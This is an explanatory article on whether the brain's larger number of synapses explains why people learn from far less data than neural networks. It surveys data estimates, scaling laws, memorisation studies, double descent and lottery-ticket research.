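# Does the brain's synapse count explain why people learn from less data than neural networks?

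## What is the sample efficiency gap, and how is brain size supposed to explain it?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns from examples by adjusting a large collection of numbers. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are such networks, and they learn from far more text than anyone could read or hear in a lifetime. People become fluent from a tiny fraction of that amount. This difference is the sample efficiency gap, and researchers disagree about its cause. One candidate is the size of the human brain, which has many more connections than any present-day network has adjustable numbers. On this view, people need less data mainly because their brains are bigger networks, so engineers don't need to look for a better learning method that evolution found.

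### The terms of the comparison

The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and N is the number of them. In training, the network produces an output for each example, and a procedure then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the output less wrong. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the task is to predict what comes next. The model receives the text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and D is the number of training tokens.

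The loss is the average error of the model's predictions, so lower is better. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The error is about 0.69 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

A synapse is a connection between two neurons, the brain's signalling cells, and its strength can change with experience. People compare synapses to the parameters of a neural network because most parameters are also connection strengths, between simple artificial units.

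Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. If one model reaches a certain loss after a billion tokens and another reaches the same loss after 100 million, the second is ten times as sample-efficient. Token counts alone are not enough to compare the sample efficiency of models that end at different losses.

### How large is the gap?

Recordings suggest that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, including overheard speech. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) uses this range to estimate that a child has heard between 24 and 84 million words by age 12. It rounds this up to 100 million and estimates that modern language models train on roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words.

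In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the developmental psychologist Michael Frank (2023) estimates a larger gap. He takes about a million words a month as a soft upper bound on what a child hears, and a tenth of that for children who grow up with little talk around them. By age five, a child has then heard somewhere between 6 and 60 million words. A 20-year-old who has read two or three books a week for years might reach 400 million. Frank compares these figures with 500 billion tokens for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and about a trillion for Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model. He concludes that the gap is four or five orders of magnitude for children and at least three for the most literate adults.

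The largest estimate comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). He assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, which gives roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. That total is consistent with 16 waking hours a day for 18 years. He estimates that frontier models, the most capable of their time, train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and he calls the difference "close to a million fold". That ratio is at the top of his range, since ten trillion tokens would be 50,000 times the human figure.

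Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of model. Samuel Knoche, a writer on the AI forum LessWrong, lists the training data of several recent models with published figures. Knoche (2026), in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, describes a 12-year-old's 100 million words as roughly four orders of magnitude below a frontier model's data, but his own list implies more than five. With the human figure held at 100 million words, and a token counted loosely as a word, the multiple grows with each generation of models:

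| Model | Training tokens | Multiple of 100 million words | Source of token count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 500 billion | 5,000 | Frank |
| Chinchilla | 1 trillion | 10,000 | Frank |
| Llama 3.1 | 15 trillion | 150,000 | Knoche |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40 trillion | 400,000 | Knoche |

The ratio also depends on which person is compared with the model. It is about 1,250 for a well-read adult compared with GPT-3, and 2.5 million for a five-year-old from a quiet home compared with Llama 3.1. The difference between words and tokens affects the ratio much less, since most tokens in English text are whole words or large pieces of them.

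A more serious difficulty is that all these ratios compare how much text each learner took in, not how much each needed to reach the same level. Developers keep adding data because it keeps lowering the loss, and the resulting models know far more law, chemistry and computer code than any 13-year-old. The size of the gap therefore depends on the test. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words, Warstadt and colleagues found that the winning models outscored Llama 2, which was trained on trillions, on the organisers' tests of grammar and language understanding. Much of the extra text looks unnecessary for those tests. But Frank points out that models with human-sized data could at best produce incoherent "autocomplete", and could not learn a new task from an explanation, as a child can learn a board game. He expects a gap to remain even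 under fair tests, because adults pass most of the evaluations that developers set for language models after encountering far less language.

The gap also exists outside language. Patel notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even if the teenager's 16 years of earlier physical experience are included, he estimates that the total is three or four orders of magnitude less than Waymo's and Tesla's self-driving systems have needed. A person can become competitive at the strategy game StarCraft II in well under a year, while DeepMind's program AlphaStar learned from about 18 years of human games and then, by Knoche's estimate, about 13,300 years of play against itself.

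### The argument from size

In its full form the size explanation has four premises:

1. A larger network needs less data than a smaller one to reach the same loss.
2. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, while frontier models have a few trillion parameters.
3. One synapse does roughly the work of one parameter.
4. The saving from size continues up to the scale of the brain, and it is large enough to close the gap.

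If all four hold, a network with 100 trillion parameters, trained by present methods on a childhood's worth of data, should learn about as well as a child. The rival algorithm explanation is that the brain learns by a better procedure, which implies that such a network would still fall far short. Other explanations include the brain's evolved structure and the richness of the senses, and any of these could explain part of the gap alongside size.

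Each premise could be false even if the others are true. The claim that larger networks need less data comes from experiments with artificial networks, and it might hold only under similar conditions, such as a steady supply of fresh text. Both counts in the second premise are uncertain. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* gives 180 to 320 trillion synapses, so the round figure of 100 trillion is rather low, and outsiders mostly have to guess at the size of frontier models. Patel uses about 5 trillion parameters. Knoche uses 150 trillion synapses and a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which makes the brain 15 times larger.

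The argument treats one synapse as equivalent to one parameter. It would be weaker if matching one parameter took many synapses, because the brain's size advantage would shrink and might disappear. If one synapse is instead equivalent to many parameters, the brain is effectively even larger than its synapse count suggests, and size could explain more of the gap.

Rough arithmetic shows how demanding the remaining premise, the fourth, is. Suppose that the brain is 20 times the size of a frontier model and that people need 100,000 times less data. For size alone to account for this, every doubling of a network would have to cut the data it needs by a factor of about 14. If the true gap, after a fair comparison, were only a thousandfold, each doubling would still have to cut the data by a factor of about five. Sample efficiency would therefore have to rise very steeply with size, and keep doing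 so over a range of sizes that experiments have barely covered. A weaker version of the explanation, in which size accounts for only part of the gap, doesn't need such a steep rise, but it no longer implies that the brain's algorithm is nothing special.

### From GPT-3 to the dispute of 2026

The comparison became more common with GPT-3. In an interview for MIT Technology Review's *Deep learning is going to be able to do everything* (2020), Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said the brain has "about 100 trillion parameters, or synapses" and GPT-3 has 175 billion. He added that people have a huge number of parameters for the amount of data they get, and that neural networks work surprisingly well with so little data per parameter, but people do better. His view is close to the size explanation but not the same, because he also expected that matching human intelligence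 would take many conceptual breakthroughs.

In a conversation published by AIhub, Hinton estimated that a person's eyes fixate perhaps 10 billion times in a life. If each fixation is one training example, the brain has 10,000 or more synapses per example. He tried a network with a similar ratio of parameters to examples on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and reported that it worked. That ratio implies a network of about half a billion parameters. The result makes the brain's ratio seem more plausible, but it doesn't show that such a ratio reduces the amount of data needed. Testing that would require comparing the network with smaller ones on the same images.

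LessWrong users took up the idea in a discussion of how many times a fact must appear in GPT-3's training data before the model learns it. One user argued that people had learned from years of sight and sound as well as text, so their real advantage might be mild, and the brain's much greater size might account for most of what remained. The user admitted that this argument was loose. Another pointed out that anyone who counts all of a person's experience as data must also count the many things a person can do that GPT-3 could not, such as walking. A later contributor to the forum compared the brain's 100 trillion synapses with the 2.2 billion seconds in a 70-year life, and noted that GPT-3 instead had fewer parameters than training tokens. This contributor suggested that the models might not have enough parameters yet.

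A brain with 100 trillion synapses has nearly 600 times as many synapses as GPT-3 had parameters, but only 20 times as many as a model with 5 trillion parameters. As models grew, the ratio of machine data to human data also rose. If the size explanation is right, a larger model should need less data to reach the same performance. The trend is weak evidence either way, because developers spent their growing budgets on both parameters and data to lower the loss, and nobody was trying to hold performance fixed and use less text.

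Hinton later drew a different lesson from the same counts. In a television interview excerpted by Digital Scholarship, he said that a chatbot with about a trillion connections knows far more than a person with 100 trillion, and suggested that the machine may have a better way of getting knowledge into its connections. The two remarks are compatible, because a small network trained on a vast amount of text may store more per connection even though a huge one trained on little text learns more per word.

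Knoche is the main recent defender of the size explanation, though only of the weaker version. He argues that people who train language models have limited computing power, which they must divide between parameters and data. Evolution was limited instead by the amount of data available in a lifetime, but it could add synapses by using more energy. The brain therefore ended up with an enormous number of synapses and very little data. For language, he treats size as one factor among several, alongside evolved structure, rich sensory experience and learning from imagined outcomes. He gives it the most weight in driving. Tesla's on-board computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters. By a simple count, the driver's brain has more than a thousand times as many synapses.

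In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the essayist Gwern Branwen suggests that brains generalise well because they are vastly over-parameterised, with far more adjustable connections than examples, and learn under conditions that discourage memorising. He proposes testing this by training a network of more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, on a small, varied body of text about the size of BabyLM. He expects ordinary training settings to fail at that scale, so on his account size is necessary but not sufficient. He also asks at what size networks stop becoming more sample-efficient, and why nobody knows.

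Patel presents the size explanation but rejects its fourth premise. He calculates from a published scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from N and D, that even infinitely many parameters would cut the data needed only about tenfold. He concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". Others explain the gap without mentioning size. Frank considers three explanations, which are evolved knowledge, the senses and social interaction. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, conceded to Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* (2026) that there is "an actual sample efficiency difference". He attributed it to evolution, because a language model starts from random numbers while a brain starts with its regions already connected to their inputs and outputs.

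Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, rejects the idea that the brain is an extremely large language model. In a comment on Knoche's essay, he grants that the idea "hangs together" and would explain both why people learn from less data and why AI has not yet matched them. But he argues that brains keep learning throughout life and plan with a model of the world, and that the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model. These are good reasons to doubt that the brain is a scaled-up language model, but they do not yet show which of the differences reduces the data people need, or by how much.

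Byrnes and Knoche came closest to a testable disagreement over driving. Byrnes holds that no known general-purpose algorithm could learn to drive like a person from the equivalent of 18 years of games, videos and books, followed by 30 hours of practice in a real car. He denies that size or cost is the obstacle. Knoche accepts that some ideas are still missing, but he gives about a 60 per cent chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2 could match human drivers after about two years of varied experience on the road. EfficientZero V2 is a game-playing system that plans using its own learned model of the game.

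## Do larger networks learn more from each example?

The size explanation assumes that a larger network needs less data than a smaller one to reach the same loss. Researchers test this with learning curves, which plot a model's loss on text outside its training data against the number of tokens it has processed. The loss falls steeply at first, then flattens towards a floor that is lower for larger models.

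If two models train on the same amount of text, the one with the lower loss has learned more from it. We can also compare how many tokens each model needs to reach a given loss. The model that needs fewer is more sample-efficient, and the ratio between the two token counts is the data saving. This ratio depends heavily on the loss chosen. As the smaller model approaches its floor, the lowest loss it can reach, its loss falls very slowly, so a small further drop can take an enormous number of tokens. The saving can't be calculated for losses below that floor because the smaller model never reaches them.

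### Learning curves for language models

The standard evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI study of models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. The training text was about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Most runs lasted 250,000 updates of roughly 524,000 tokens each, so they went through the text nearly six times. The paper's counts of tokens processed in training include these repeats.

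The larger models reached any given loss after fewer updates and fewer tokens. The smallest model that could reach a given loss needed almost 100 times as much data as a very large one. This comparison favors the large model, because the smallest model reaches that loss only at the flat end of its curve, where more data barely lowers the loss.

How much data a larger model saves depends on how close the smaller model is to the lowest loss it can reach. Kaplan and colleagues calculated two cases from a formula fitted to their curves. In the first, the smaller model is trained to within 2 per cent of its lowest possible loss, and it needs 7.7 times as many updates as a model 2.7 times its size needs to reach the same loss. In the second, the smaller model is the size that reaches the loss with the least computing, and a model 2.2 times its size needs only 45 per cent fewer updates. Token counts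 fall in the same proportion as updates, so each doubling of size cuts the data needed by a factor of about four in the first case and about 1.7 in the second.

Both factors are below the 14 per doubling that the strong size explanation requires, and below the five per doubling it requires if the true gap is only a thousandfold. The curves also don't extend to networks near the brain's size. The largest model had about 1/67,000 as many parameters as the brain has synapses, using the usual count of 100 trillion synapses.

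### Why larger models still get more data

Despite these findings, developers give their larger models more text, because they follow a compute-optimal rule. The rule splits a fixed amount of computing between model size and data so that the loss is lowest. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the same amount can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in computing for size. With ten times the computing, they recommended a model about five times larger and twice the text. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, summarise the later rule from DeepMind's Chinchilla work, under which parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion.

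Under either rule, a larger model is trained on more data, but it also ends at a lower loss. Suppose a developer has 100 times more computing power and follows the later rule. The new model is ten times larger than the old one and is trained on ten times as many tokens. It reaches the old model's final loss after fewer tokens than the old model used. The developer could stop there and save data, but most of the computing power would go unused.

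A model larger than the compute-optimal size can reach the same loss with less data, but training it takes more compute. A model 2.2 times the optimal size needs 45 per cent fewer tokens and about 20 per cent more compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) rightly lists the sample efficiency of large models as a separate finding from the advice on how to divide a compute budget.

Another rule from Kaplan and colleagues can be misread in the same way. They found that a model eight times as large needs about five times as much data to avoid a penalty from overfitting, which means fitting the training text at the expense of new text. They measured this penalty against the loss that the same model would reach with unlimited text, so a larger model can have a larger penalty and still reach a lower loss than a smaller model trained on the same data.

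The amount of language a child receives is more or less fixed, so the developer's rule matters little for a comparison with people. That comparison depends on how much more a larger network learns from the same amount of language.

### Images, games and mathematics

Size also helps networks that classify images. In *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners* (2020), Chen, Kornblith, Geoffrey Hinton and other Google researchers tested this on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They first trained each network on all the photographs without labels. They made two altered copies of each photograph by cropping it and distorting its colours, and the network learned to match the copies and tell them apart from other photographs. They then fine-tuned the network (trained it further for a particular task) on the labels of 1 per cent, 10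 per cent or all of the photographs. The table gives the percentage of test photographs each network classified correctly. Some networks had selective kernels, a mechanism that adjusts how much weight the network gives to its different channels.

| Parameters | Selective kernels | 1% of labels | 10% of labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 million | no | 57.9 | 68.4 | 76.3 |
| 94 million | no | 66.3 | 73.9 | 79.1 |
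| 233 million | no | 70.2 | 76.6 | 81.1 |
| 354 million | yes | 74.2 | 79.4 | 82.9 |
| 795 million | yes | 74.9 | 80.1 | 83.1 |

A tenfold increase in size made up for a tenfold cut in labels. The network with 233 million parameters did slightly better with 1 per cent of the labels than the one with 24 million did with 10 per cent, and slightly better with 10 per cent than the smaller one did with all of them. Each doubling in size therefore cut the labels needed by about half. The gains nearly stopped at larger sizes, and going from 354 to 795 million parameters added less than one percentage point of accuracy.

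The larger networks needed fewer labels, but they were trained on just as many images. Every network had trained on all 1.28 million images 800 times before it was given any labels. When Chen and colleagues trained networks on labels alone, larger networks still needed fewer labels, but the difference was smaller. Design also mattered. With 1 per cent of the labels, a network with 140 million parameters and selective kernels scored 70.6 per cent, slightly more than the plain network with 233 million.

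A network can be large enough to store a skill but too small to learn it from a few labelled examples without a larger network's help. The researchers used a large fine-tuned network to label all the photographs, then trained a network with 24 million parameters on those labels. The small network reached 73.9 per cent accuracy, although people had labelled only 1 per cent of the photographs. A network of the same size trained directly on the human labels had reached 57.9 per cent.

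In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards by trial and error, and its data are its own interactions with a game or simulated world. One such program, DreamerV3, learns a model of its surroundings and practises inside that model. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* compares six versions of DreamerV3, with 12 to 400 million parameters, on the survival game Crafter and on a task in a three-dimensional environment. Larger versions scored higher and needed less interaction.

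DreamerV3 also needed less interaction when it made more updates for each step of experience. A larger network does more computing on every example, so its advantage may come from the extra computing rather than the extra connections. The same problem arises with language models, since Kaplan and colleagues estimate that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A brain with more synapses presumably also does more computing on each experience, so size could still explain why people need less data. But a smaller network that trained longer on each example might do as well.

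Reinforcement learning is now also a common last stage in training language models to reason. Tan and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. Each model wrote several answers to a problem, a program marked them right or wrong, and training made the right ones more likely. When tested on 500 other problems after training, the base models with 7 billion parameters failed on 71 per cent, those with 32 billion on 49 per cent and those with 72 billion on 44 per cent.

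The larger models also gained more from each additional problem. For a model with N parameters trained on D problems, the researchers fitted

log L = −k(N) log D + E(N), with k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N),

where L is the share of test problems the model gets wrong and E(N) sets its starting level. The slope k rises with size but can never exceed K. For the base models, K is about 0.16 and N₀ is about 17 billion parameters, which is the size at which the slope is half its maximum. On this fit, doubling the number of training problems cuts the failures of a 7-billion-parameter model by about 3 per cent, those of a 72-billion-parameter model by 9 per cent, and those of an infinitely large one by 11 per cent. Most of the benefit of size has therefore already arrived at 72 billion. Models from the Llama 3 family, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, followed the same formula with an even lower maximum slope.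 No model in the study was larger than 72 billion, so the levelling off beyond that point is an extrapolation.

These comparisons don't isolate size either, because each model had already learned from text, and the larger ones had learned more. Even a large model can start with almost no chance of producing the output that training rewards. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), researchers tried to train a model with 8 billion parameters by rewarding it for producing a particular target sequence. Its initial probability of producing the sequence was 0.0 per cent, and it never did so during training, so it never received a reward to learn from.

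### Memorising and generalising

The learning curves of Kaplan and colleagues are good evidence that larger models learn more from each example by picking up regularities in language that hold beyond their training text, not merely by storing the example. The curves show loss on text that the models had not trained on. Loss on books and Wikipedia, which came from outside the training collection, also fell in parallel as the models grew.

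Larger networks also memorise faster. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The larger models needed fewer passes through the text to memorise 90 per cent of it. Neither overfitting nor the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, fully explains the difference. Larger models generally memorised more even before their performance on new text began to get worse, and the pattern persisted when all sizes had the same learning rate.

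Larger models also forgot less. The researchers trained each model once on a batch of new text, resumed ordinary training, and checked how much of the batch the model could still predict. The share dropped quickly and then settled at a level that was higher for larger models.

Tirumala and colleagues counted a token as memorised if the model's top prediction for it was correct. This definition is loose, because a model trained on English will predict many words correctly without having stored anything. Tests of word-for-word recall measure memorisation more directly. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), models with 8 billion parameters needed fewer repetitions to memorise passages than models with 1 or 3 billion.

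The contrast is sharper at larger scales. *Democratizing AI* (2025) trained existing models further on 200 documents. After six passes, models with up to 13 billion parameters could reproduce less than 1 per cent of the documents on average, while Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters could reproduce 47 per cent and Llama 3.1 of the same size 67 per cent. After a single pass, the 70-billion-parameter models could already reproduce about 5 per cent, more than the smaller models could after six.

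How much a model memorises depends on its family as well as its size. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found that the memorised share rises by roughly the same amount each time model size doubles, but that the rate differs widely between model families. For example, OLMo 3 models memorise less than OLMo 2 models of the same size.

Some of the extra speed applies equally to useful and useless content. *TRAP* (2026) reports fine-tuning models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters on 20 to 3,268 examples. Some of the content followed patterns that a model could learn, and some could only be memorised. Models of every size learned the patterns and memorised the other content, and size mostly affected how fast they did it. In one comparison the largest model seemed to memorise less than the smallest, but the researchers had trained it at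 a tenth of the learning rate.

*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports findings that fit the size explanation less well. As the training data grew, models memorised more until they reached the limit of what they could store. Beyond that limit, they memorised less about each example and learned more general patterns instead. Models of different sizes performed very similarly on datasets small enough for the smallest model to store in full.

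A network with 100 trillion parameters could presumably store many times as much as a child hears. If the same pattern held at that scale, a lack of space would never force the network to generalise. Something else would have to, which is why Gwern Branwen's version of the size explanation requires training conditions that discourage memorising.

### Where extra size did not help

Some failures of larger networks to learn faster probably reflect poor training settings more than a limit on the benefits of size. In the experiment with 200 documents, the Llama model with 405 billion parameters memorised more slowly than the one with 70 billion. *Democratizing AI* attributes this to using the same training settings for all models, since very large ones likely need their own.

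Whether a larger network learns more can also depend on the task. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Guiding World Models with Non-Curated Data* (2025) reports that a larger version of DreamerV3 did better at making a simulated two-legged robot run but worse at making a four-legged one walk. Tan and colleagues found that training on mathematics made some of their larger models worse at logic puzzles, most clearly those with 14 billion parameters. The same training did little to improve models of any size on programming and science questions.

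Larger models can also lose their advantage when data is scarce. Kaplan and colleagues found that on a small fixed dataset, larger models stopped improving and began to overfit. However, the researchers had not adjusted their safeguards against overfitting to the size of the model or dataset.

Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, trained networks of various sizes to predict what would happen next in each of 26 Atari video games. For each game, Kim used only 100,000 interactions, equivalent to about two hours of human play, collected from a program that already played well. In some games, prediction kept improving with size once the network was large enough to fit its training data. In others, larger networks predicted worse, although the amount of data and the range of network sizes were the same.

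Kim also trained a single network on all 26 games. Once this network was large enough to fit its data, making it even larger improved its results on every game, including those where extra size had hurt before. This suggests that varied experience helps a large network generalise from little data about any one task, as it might help a person. But the joint network also had 26 times as much data, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

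## Why would a larger network need fewer examples?

Classical statistics predicts the opposite of what these learning curves show. A model with more parameters should need more examples, because the examples have to determine every parameter. If it has more parameters than examples, it can fit its training data perfectly, including chance patterns, and should then do badly on new data. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) describes the textbook advice as finding a sweet spot between a model so small that it misses real patterns and one so large that it picks up false ones.

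By that standard, the brain is far too large for its data. By the usual counts, a 12-year-old has about a million synapses for every word heard, although words are only part of what a brain learns from. By contrast, developers who follow the Chinchilla rule use about 20 tokens for each parameter (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, *Pre-training under infinite compute*, 2025). The size explanation therefore needs a reason why a learner with far more parameters than examples should generalise at all.

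### Double descent

When researchers enlarge a model but keep its training data fixed, its error on new data often falls, rises to a peak near the size at which the model can just fit every training example, and then falls again. Belkin and colleagues called this pattern double descent and found it in neural networks, regression and decision trees. Some specialists already knew about the peak, and *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites work on it from as early as 1989.

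A small regression problem shows how the pattern arises. Suppose a number is a weighted sum of 100 features plus some noise, and there are 40 examples to learn from. The squared weights add up to 1, which is the total signal, and the noise has a variance of 0.04. The first ten features carry half the signal, and the other 90 share the rest equally. A model of size p uses only the first p features. When p is below 40, its weights are the ones that give the smallest squared error on the examples. When p is above 40, many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly, and it uses the set with the smallest sum of squares.

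For independent, normally distributed features, Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derive the expected squared error on new examples exactly. With n examples, noise variance σ², signal S in the features the model uses and signal U in those it ignores, the error is

(U + σ²) × (1 + p / (n − p − 1)) when p ≤ n − 2, and

S × (1 − n/p) + (U + σ²) × (1 + n / (p − n − 1)) when p ≥ n + 2.

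In between, it is infinite. With ten features, for instance, U is 0.5 and the error is 0.54 × (1 + 10/29), or 0.73. Other sizes give the following:

| Features used | Expected error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 1.86 |
| 40 | infinite |
| 50 | 1.87 |
| 60 | 1.07 |
| 80 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.67 |

With 40 features, only one set of weights fits the 40 examples exactly, and those weights often have to be enormous to reproduce the noise. With 100 features, infinitely many sets fit exactly, and the smallest weights that do so are much smaller.

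The largest model ends up slightly better than the best small one. By the same formula, the ten-feature model would need 54 examples to match the full model's performance with 40, so a tenfold increase in size reduces the data needed by about a quarter. Knowing in advance which features matter can help far more, so extra size is a poor substitute for that knowledge in this problem. Suppose that the features come in order of usefulness and that the signal falls off steeply, with the jth feature's share proportional to 1/j². The best model then uses about 14 features and has an error of 0.12, while a model with all 100 has an error of 0.67.

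Size also helps only if the learner tends toward the right kind of solution. Belkin and colleagues fitted curves to ten points using either 40 or 4,000 random features. Both curves passed through every point, but the one with 4,000 features was smoother, and the size of its weights, on a common scale, was 159 instead of 695. Smooth curves suit many real problems, so a larger set of perfect fits is likely to contain a better one. But a learner that picked among them at random would gain nothing from the larger set.

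Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, generalises the point. A good learner, on this account, can represent almost anything but has a soft preference for simple solutions. Wilson fitted polynomials to data of varying complexity and penalised high powers more heavily than low ones. The penalised 15th-order polynomial did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial, whatever the amount of data. A long-established bound expresses the same idea. With probability at least 1 − δ,

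error on new data ≤ training error + Δ √[(log(1/P) + log(1/δ)) / 2n],

where Δ is the range of possible errors and P is the weight that the learner's prior gives to the solution it finds. The number of parameters doesn't appear. A larger network can therefore have a better guarantee from the same number of examples, if its extra size lets it find a solution that the prior favours more.

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) disputes the usual reading of double descent curves. In linear regression, adding features increases the model's capacity to fit the data only until the peak. After that, added features improve the set of patterns the model has to work with. Each process has an ordinary error curve, and the double descent comes from plotting one after the other. If this is right, a raw count of parameters or synapses is a poor measure of a learner's flexibility once the count exceeds the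 number of examples.

### When more is always better

The peak largely disappears when the learner uses the right amount of regularisation. Ridge regression minimises the squared training error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. A larger λ keeps the weights smaller and stops the model from fitting noise. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves for one class of problems that a larger model is never worse than a smaller one if each uses its best λ. The proof requires data that vary equally in every direction, which real images and text do not.

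Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, removed that restriction. For n examples, k features and a ridge penalty δ, they proved that

min over δ of E(n, k′, δ) ≤ min over δ of E(n, k, δ) whenever k′ ≥ k,

where E is their estimate of the error on new data. The inequality is strict if k′ is greater than k and the task contains anything the model can learn. Error then falls steadily as the model grows, and the best model is infinitely large.

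The theorem applies only to random-feature regression, which amounts to a network with one hidden layer whose incoming connections keep their random starting values, so training changes only the output weights. It also requires finding the best penalty for each size. The estimate E treats the features as normally distributed, and its derivation is not rigorous, but Simon and colleagues expect it to become exact as the numbers of examples and features grow together. It closely matched their experiments, including one with 256 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images.

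No comparable theorem covers real networks, which change their internal features during training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes two ways of taking a network's width to infinity. In one, the features stay fixed at their starting values, as in random-feature regression. In the other, which is more realistic, the network still learns features. Some evidence from language models suggests that the pattern carries over to real networks. Kim and colleagues found that loss on a small fixed dataset fell steadily with model size once they had tuned the regularisation.

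### More subnetworks to choose from

The theorem shows that size can help but explains little about what a large trained network does differently. According to one proposal, a large network starts with more parts that happen to be close to something useful. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) trained networks on images, removed the connections with the smallest weights, reset the remaining connections to their original starting values, and trained this small subnetwork alone. Subnetworks with less than 10 to 20 per cent of the connections matched the accuracy of the whole network without needing more training steps. They called these subnetworks winning tickets.

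The starting values mattered as well as the wiring. In a network with 266,000 weights, a winning ticket with 21 per cent of the connections reached its lowest validation loss 38 per cent sooner than the full network. The same wiring with new random starting values took 2.5 times as long as the ticket to reach its lowest loss.

A larger network contains vastly more subnetworks, so it should be more likely to contain a good one. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) supports this by proving that sufficiently large random networks contain good subnetworks before any training. There also seem to be many of these subnetworks, or "winning tickets". *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?* (Grosse and Backes, 2020) found a different one in each training run, with no more overlap than chance would produce.

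It is much less certain that this lets large networks learn from fewer examples. Frankle and Carbin present the idea that training seeks out lucky subnetworks as an untested conjecture. They counted training steps on the same set of images, and a network that needs fewer steps doesn't necessarily need fewer images. The lucky subnetworks in larger networks were more accurate but had little advantage in training speed.

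### Averaging over many solutions

A random-feature model measures how similar two inputs are by averaging over its k features. With few features, the result depends heavily on which ones the model drew. The variance of this average falls in proportion to 1/k, so a wider model is a less noisy version of the infinitely wide one. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) traces the 1/N part of the error in large models to this variance. Doubling the network's size therefore halves this part of the error, and making the network 20 times larger removes 95 per cent of it.

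Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, tested averaging directly. They trained image networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 after replacing a fifth of the labels with random ones. Single networks had the familiar peak in loss. They also added noise during training so that each network kept moving among good solutions, then averaged the predictions from eight such runs. The loss of the averaged predictions had no clear peak. When all the labels were random, a single network near the peak had a loss of 8.66 because it gave high probability to wrong classes. The average had a loss of 2.30, the same as giving each of the ten classes equal probability, which is the best possible with random labels.

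This is good evidence that the peak comes largely from settling on one solution out of many. It is weaker evidence about the second descent, because the averaging was across separate runs. A single wide network may do something similar internally, but the experiment did not test this.

### Why separate networks learn different things

Averaging also improves networks that show no sign of a peak. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue that variance does not explain this improvement. On their account, real data have several features that could each identify the same thing. Suppose that most photographs of cars show both wheels and headlights, and a few show only one of them. A network's random starting values determine which feature it learns first. Once it can recognise wheels, it classifies most of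 the cars correctly, so little error remains to train it to recognise headlights. It memorises the few training photographs without wheels and fails on new ones like them. Another network with different starting values may learn headlights instead, and an average of several networks uses both features.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved that this happens for a simple two-layer network and data with the right structure. A single network's test error is close to half of a constant μ, even though it makes no errors on the training examples. Averaging the outputs of a modest number of networks reduces the error to at most 0.01μ. A single network of the original size reaches the same low error if it is trained to copy the averaged outputs on the same examples. The original network was therefore large enough to learn all the features, but its training did not lead it to learn them.

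Their experiments suggest that size alone doesn't produce this kind of gain. They trained ten networks separately, averaged them, and compared the result with training the ten jointly as one large network. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. For networks with fixed features, the single-network score is the best of ten.

| Network | One alone | Average of ten | Ten trained as one |
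|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-28-2, learns features | 76.4 | 81.1 | 73.2 |
| ResNet-34, learns features | 71.7 | 76.9 | 68.9 |
| ResNet-10-4, fixed features | 31.9 | 38.3 | 41.5 |
| SimpleCNN-10-6, fixed features | 19.0 | 26.5 | 28.3 |

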